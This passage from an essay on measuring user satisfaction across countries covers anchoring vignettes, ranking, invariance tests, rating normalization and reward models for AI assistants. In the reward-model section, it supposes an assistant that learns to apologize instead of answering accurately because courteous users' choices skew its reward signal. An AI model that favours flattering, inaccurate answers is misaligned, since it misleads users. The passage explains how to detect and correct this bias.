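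*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) applied the method to political efficacy, asking 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents reported having more say, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China.

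Respondents also rated five fictional people who lacked clean drinking water. Alison, who has the most say, supports an opposition candidate who is likely to win. Moses, who has the least, can't vote and "suffers in silence". The simplest correction replaces each respondent's self-rating with its position relative to their ratings of these five people. Respondents who rate themselves below Moses score 1, those level with him score 2, those between him and the next person score 3, and so on up to 11 for those above Alison. On this measure, the ranking of the two countries reversed. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below Moses.

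King and colleagues also fitted a model that estimated where people in each country placed the boundaries between answers. After controls for age, sex and education, China scored 0.67 standard deviations above Mexico without the vignettes and 0.36 below it with them. Chinese respondents needed much less influence to choose "little say" over "no say at all" than Mexican respondents did.

The researchers had no independent measure of political efficacy to confirm the vignette correction, so they also tested the method on eyesight in China and Slovakia. People's descriptions of their own vision showed no clear difference between the countries. Both an eye chart and the vignette-corrected ratings showed that the Chinese respondents had worse vision than the Slovak respondents.

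The method adds several questions to a survey, but the statistical model lets researchers ask them of only some respondents. It also assumes *response consistency*, meaning that people judge themselves and the fictional characters by the same standards, and *vignette equivalence*, meaning that everyone understands a description as showing the same level of whatever the survey measures. When King and colleagues considered asking about someone who could run 20 kilometers, some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar, and therefore less healthy than someone who could run only five.

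Later tests found that such problems were common. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015) examined vignettes on eight health topics in ten countries. In half of the 80 combinations of country and topic, fewer than 60% of respondents put the five vignettes in the intended order, even with ties counted as correct. A stricter test of whether groups saw the same distance between vignettes rejected vignette equivalence for all eight topics. The evidence for response consistency was stronger, though the researchers could test it only for vision and mobility.

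Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, found evidence against both assumptions among older people in England, although more than 93% of them had ordered the vignettes consistently. The correction also slightly lowered the correlation between self-ratings and objective measures, from 0.508 to 0.459 for cognition and from 0.421 to 0.401 for mobility. Bago d'Uva and colleagues suggest describing specific activities and frequencies instead of using phrases such as "has difficulty". They cite a study of drinking, a more narrowly defined topic, in which vignettes did improve agreement with an objective measure.

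An AI developer could ask users to rate reference conversations instead of fictional people. In one, a user asks for a museum's opening hours and gets the right answer at once. In another, the user gets it after correcting the assistant twice, and in a third, the user never gets it. Conversations that differ in warmth would be a poor choice, because if users in one country disliked a blunt one, the correction would treat their dislike as a strict use of the scale.

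Response consistency could still fail, because people may be more courteous about their own assistant than about a stranger's. In *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues asked people to describe and rate their own health, and later to rate vignettes based on those descriptions. A developer could use the same test by showing users a disguised version of an earlier conversation and checking whether they rated it lower than before.

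Researchers can also use vignettes to detect incomparable ratings instead of correcting them. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for crossnational incomparability of survey measures* uses them in nine European countries to identify those where people use a scale differently. A developer could then stop comparing average ratings from those countries and would not have to rely on corrected ratings.

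### Ranking instead of rating

People who rank answers can't favor high numbers or avoid the ends of a scale. Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009), in *Rating versus ranking*, tested ranking with students in 16 countries, who read short scenarios and ranked their three favorite solutions. Harzing reports that ranking eliminated acquiescence, extreme responding and midpoint responding.

Ranking removes differences in people's average score and spread by design, because everyone who ranks three options uses first, second and third place once each. This doesn't prove that ranking is a better measure of what people want than rating.

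Ranking also discards information about overall satisfaction. A user who loves three answers can rank them in the same order as a user who finds all three useless. A developer could recover some of this information by adding a fixed alternative to the ranking, such as doing the task without AI. If 10% of users in one country and 40% in another preferred the alternative, the assistant would probably be serving users in the second country less well. But the alternative may also be better there, for example because of a good local search engine.

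Rankings have the same weaknesses as choices between two answers, such as people's reluctance to reject an apology and differences in how consistently they choose. Some people tend to pick whatever they see first. Randomizing the order keeps this tendency from favoring a particular answer, but the tendency still makes their choices less consistent.

Ranking also takes more effort. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, but the user has to read all four. Paid raters are more willing to do this than a user trying to finish an email.

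### Testing items and freeing those that fail

When a survey has several questions about the same thing, an analyst can test whether each one works the same way in both groups. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Fit a model in which every question works the same way in both groups.
2. Let one question at a time work differently, and check whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain.
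3. Use a stricter standard of significance to allow for the number of questions tested.
4. Fit the model again with the failed questions free to differ, and compare the groups' averages.

*Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in a survey of 2,617 dating platform users about AI agents that chat with potential partners on a user's behalf. Most people answered in Russian, and 232 in English. Four questions were about using an agent, and three were about encountering someone else's.

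Two of the seven questions failed the test, and both were about encountering other people's agents. Among people equally open to such agents, those answering in English chose the most negative options more often, such as "strange and frightening" for two agents talking to each other. If that question otherwise worked the same way in both languages, someone one standard deviation below average in openness would choose "strange and frightening" about 8% of the time in Russian and 55% in English.

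In the original model, the English group was 0.07 standard deviations more open to other people's agents than the Russian group, a difference that could have been due to chance. When the researchers let the parameters for the two questions differ between groups, the difference rose to 0.20. The English group seemed somewhat more open to these agents but also more inclined to choose harsh answers, and these effects had nearly canceled out in the original model.

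The new average is fragile, however. Once the researchers stopped assuming that two of the three questions about other people's agents worked the same way across groups, only one question, about a group chat between people and agents, was left for comparing the groups on that topic. Baumgartner and Weijters, in *Methodological issues in cross-cultural research*, recommend at least two comparable questions for each thing a survey measures. Leshchikova and colleagues also caution that the English sample was small, that people chose their own language, and that the translated options may have differed in emotional force.

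Such tests can miss acquiescence, as they can miss the courtesy in the earlier example. *Does Acquiescence Disagree with Measurement Invariance Testing?* (2023) simulated two groups, one of which tended to agree with everything. When the questionnaire contained both positive and negative statements, the tests detected strong acquiescence, and adding a separate factor for it fixed the problem. When all the statements were worded in the same direction, the tests detected no problem.

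A satisfaction survey could include both "The answer solved my problem" and "I still need help with this" to detect respondents who tend to agree with any statement. But Baumgartner and Weijters report that East Asian respondents are more likely than Western ones to agree with both a statement and its opposite. For comparisons between these groups, they recommend questions instead of statements. The survey could ask, for example, "How well did the answer solve your problem?"

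For a survey with one question, Padgett's method needs only the number of people in each country who chose each answer. A penalty pulls the countries' estimates together unless the data clearly separate them, and the analyst repeats the estimation with weaker and stronger penalties. Padgett suggests flagging a country if its average stays more than about 0.25 standard deviations from the overall average, or if its answers separate people at least 10% more or less sharply than usual, provided the difference is statistically reliable.

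As the Indonesia example showed, the method can't tell generous raters from happy ones. It is also less useful for comparing only two countries, because there is no wider group to show which one is unusual. A developer could use it on star ratings from many countries to decide where to collect a second measure first.

### Modeling severity and normalizing ratings

A *severity model* estimates how harsh each rater is and removes this from their ratings, much like the multilevel models of offensiveness ratings. It requires raters to judge some of the same answers, but Korean and Brazilian raters, for example, would have no answers in common if they rated only their own conversations. Translated answers or bilingual raters could provide this overlap, though the translation or the choice of raters might affect the result. A rater's severity, like a country's average harshness, may also reflect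 real values, which the model would remove too.

*Per-person normalization* is simpler. It subtracts a person's average rating $\bar x_i$ from each of their ratings and divides by the standard deviation $s_i$ of their ratings:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij}-\bar x_i}{s_i}$$

This method works well if everyone rates a similar mix of answers and differs only in how they use the scale. But if users rate their own conversations, it can erase a real difference in satisfaction. For example, a person in country A and a person in country B might use a 100-point scale in exactly the same way, but give different ratings because the assistant works much better in country A.

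| | Ratings of three conversations | After normalization | After rescaling with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User in country A | 70, 80, 90 | −1, 0, 1 | 0.83, 1.00, 1.17 |
| User in country B | 20, 30, 40 | −1, 0, 1 | 0.00, 0.17, 0.33 |

Normalization removes the entire 50-point gap between the average ratings of the user in country A and the user in country B. It also reverses the order of two answers, so the one that the user in B rated 40 now scores higher than the one that the user in A rated 70. A reward model trained on the normalized ratings would learn to score the worse answer higher.

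The last column uses a formula that King and colleagues give to explain how vignettes work. Each user also rates a poor reference answer, $z_1$, and a good one, $z_2$. The rescaled rating is

$$\frac{x-z_1}{z_2-z_1}$$

Both users in the example rated the reference answers 20 and 80, so the gap in satisfaction remains. If the user in country B had rated them 10 and 40 instead, the rescaled ratings would be 0.33, 0.67 and 1.00. The gap between the two users' averages would shrink from 0.83 to 0.33, because that user's harsher use of the scale would account for part of it. The formula becomes unstable for people who rate the two reference answers almost equally, so a developer might estimate one correction for a whole group instead.

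Baumgartner and Weijters advise against normalizing people's ratings with the same questions an analyst wants to compare, because those answers reflect both opinions and answering habits. They describe a group correction based on *control questions*, which are unrelated to the survey's topic and to one another. The analyst calculates how often each group uses each answer across the control questions, then converts these shares into scores on a normal distribution. One simple way is to use the midpoint of each answer's percentile range.

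| Stars | Share in country A | Score | Share in country B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −1.64 | 2% | −2.33 |
| 2 | 20% | −0.84 | 8% | −1.55 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.00 | 20% | −0.84 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.84 | 30% | −0.13 |
| 5 | 10% | 1.64 | 40% | 0.84 |

After the correction, five stars in country B count the same as four in country A. Because the correction is based on unrelated control questions, the adjusted ratings can still show that users in one country are more satisfied with the assistant than users in the other. However, the method assumes that users in both countries hold similar opinions on average across the control questions. These questions also make the survey longer, although a developer could ask them of only some users.

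Baumgartner and Weijters report an example in which French-speaking Belgians seemed to need more predictability than Dutch-speaking Belgians, but this correction removed the difference. That result matched what the researchers had expected, which is weaker support for the correction than a match with an outside measure would have been.

### Reward models for groups and individuals

A developer who knows that countries behave differently might train a separate reward model for each, or one model that takes the user's country as an input. This prevents one country's habits from distorting the scores used in another, but it doesn't separate habits from wants. In a comparison of answers A and B, a model for group $g$ learns

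$$r_{gA}-r_{gB} = (u_{gA}-u_{gB}) + (b_{gA}-b_{gB})$$

Here $u$ is how much the group values an answer, and $b$ is how much its habits favor choosing that answer. Training rewards the model only for predicting choices, which depend on the sum of the differences in $u$ and $b$.

Suppose two groups both value an accurate answer two units more than an apologetic but inaccurate one. Members of the first group choose the accurate answer 88% of the time. Members of the second group hesitate to reject an apology, so they choose the accurate answer only 40% of the time. A reward model trained on the second group's choices would score the apologetic answer about 0.41 higher, and an assistant trained on that model would learn to apologize instead of getting the answer right.

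Models of individual users have the same weakness. More data about a courteous person makes the model more confident about what they will choose, but it can't show whether they chose an answer out of courtesy or because they liked it. A model that infers hidden types of user could group people by their manners and treat those groups as if they held different values.

To anchor the scores, the developer could ask some members of the second group to choose privately between the same two answers before a task that pays them for a correct result. Suppose 88% choose the accurate one. If these choices reveal what people want, the accurate answer should lead by 2. The difference between that lead and the learned score is 2.41, which estimates how much courtesy favors the apology. The developer could then subtract 2.41 from the scores of other apologetic answers.

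The anchor could also mislead the developer. Payment makes accuracy more important, so people who reject the apologetic answer when money is at stake might still prefer it in a casual conversation. The developer would then remove a real preference. Courtesy may also be stronger for some apologies than for others, so the developer would need to test the correction on answers not used to estimate it.

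### Checking a signal in each market

A developer can also compare a behavioral signal with a second measure within each country. Suppose 30% of tasks fail in each of two countries, and the developer can verify the outcomes of a sample.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down after a failed task | 20% | 5% |
| Thumbs-down after a successful task | 1% | 1% |
| Thumbs-down overall | 6.7% | 2.2% |

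The overall rates suggest that the assistant serves country B three times as well. To correct them, let $d$ be the overall rate of thumbs-down clicks, $a$ the rate after failures and $b$ the rate after successes. The share of tasks that failed is

$$p = \frac{d-b}{a-b}$$

This gives the correct 30% in both countries. The developer could then apply the formula to later data without checking every task, as long as users' clicking habits stayed the same.

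When clicks are rare, the correction needs a large sample to be precise. If the developer saw 50 thumbs-down clicks after 1,000 failed tasks in country B, the 95% confidence interval for the click rate after failures would run from about 3.6% to 6.4%. Because of that uncertainty alone, the estimated share of failed tasks could range from about 22% to 45%.

The second measure should also have different sources of error. An eye chart is a good check on people's descriptions of their vision because politeness doesn't affect which letters they can read. The survey of dating-app users offers a weaker check. A score based on people's other answers predicted whether they said they would fully engage with someone else's agent. About 38% of the highest-scoring quarter said they would, compared with none of the lowest-scoring quarter. But a habit of giving enthusiastic answers could affect both the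 score and the answer it predicted, and Leshchikova and colleagues leave comparisons with actual behavior to future work.

A short anonymous survey is cheap, but the order of its questions can affect the answers. Baumgartner and Weijters describe an experiment in which German and Chinese participants rated their satisfaction with their studies and with life. The two ratings had a correlation of about 0.50 in both countries when the question about life came first, but 0.78 in Germany and 0.36 in China when the question about studies came first. The researchers attributed this to Chinese participants taking more care not to repeat information they had already given. An AI survey that asked about accuracy before overall satisfaction might therefore make accuracy seem less important to Chinese users than it is. Asking about overall satisfaction first would avoid this problem.

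Interviews can reveal why someone clicked or stayed silent, but they cost more, and people may be polite to the interviewer too. Courtesy has less influence on whether people use something later, although that also depends on their alternatives. A conclusion supported by a survey, an interview and later use is stronger than one supported by any of them alone.

### A minimal design for two countries

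A developer with users in two countries could start with about ten everyday tasks that have verifiable results, such as finding a train connection or fixing a spreadsheet formula. Participants in both countries should have similar experience with AI and work in their own language. The developer would then collect five things:

- the outcome of each task, with half the participants in each country randomly assigned to an older, less accurate version of the assistant
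- the usual signals, such as thumbs, thanks, complaints, edits and conversation length
- an anonymous answer to whether the participant got what they needed, followed by a rating of the conversation from 0 to 100
- ratings of three reference conversations that show a quick success, a success after corrections and a failure
- a private choice between a warm and a brief style for one more task, with equally accurate answers in both styles

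Participants should receive the style they choose, so that the choice has a consequence. The main comparison is between people in different countries who did the same task with the same outcome.

| Result | Most likely problem | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| One country has more failed tasks | The assistant works worse there | Fix the assistant, and don't normalize the gap away |
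| After the same outcome, both their own ratings and the reference ratings are lower in one country | People use the scale differently | Rescale ratings with the reference conversations |
| After the same outcome, thumbs differ but the reference ratings match | Habits of giving feedback differ | Calibrate thumbs separately in each country |
| The older version causes more failures in both countries, but thumbs-down clicks rise in only one | Thumbs don't respond to quality in the other | Use another signal to compare versions there |
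| Task outcomes match, but people choose different styles | People want different things | Offer different styles |

More than one of these results can appear at once. For example, users in one country might prefer a warm style and also avoid clicking thumbs-down. The developer should then use a warm style for them, but not count the absence of a thumbs-down as approval.

The study could be fairly small if the difference in feedback is large. If users in one country give a thumbs-down after 20% of failures and users in another do so after 5%, the study would need about 75 failed tasks per country to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 30% of tasks fail, that requires about 250 participants per country doing one task each. Estimating a correction precisely enough to use in training would take thousands more participants.
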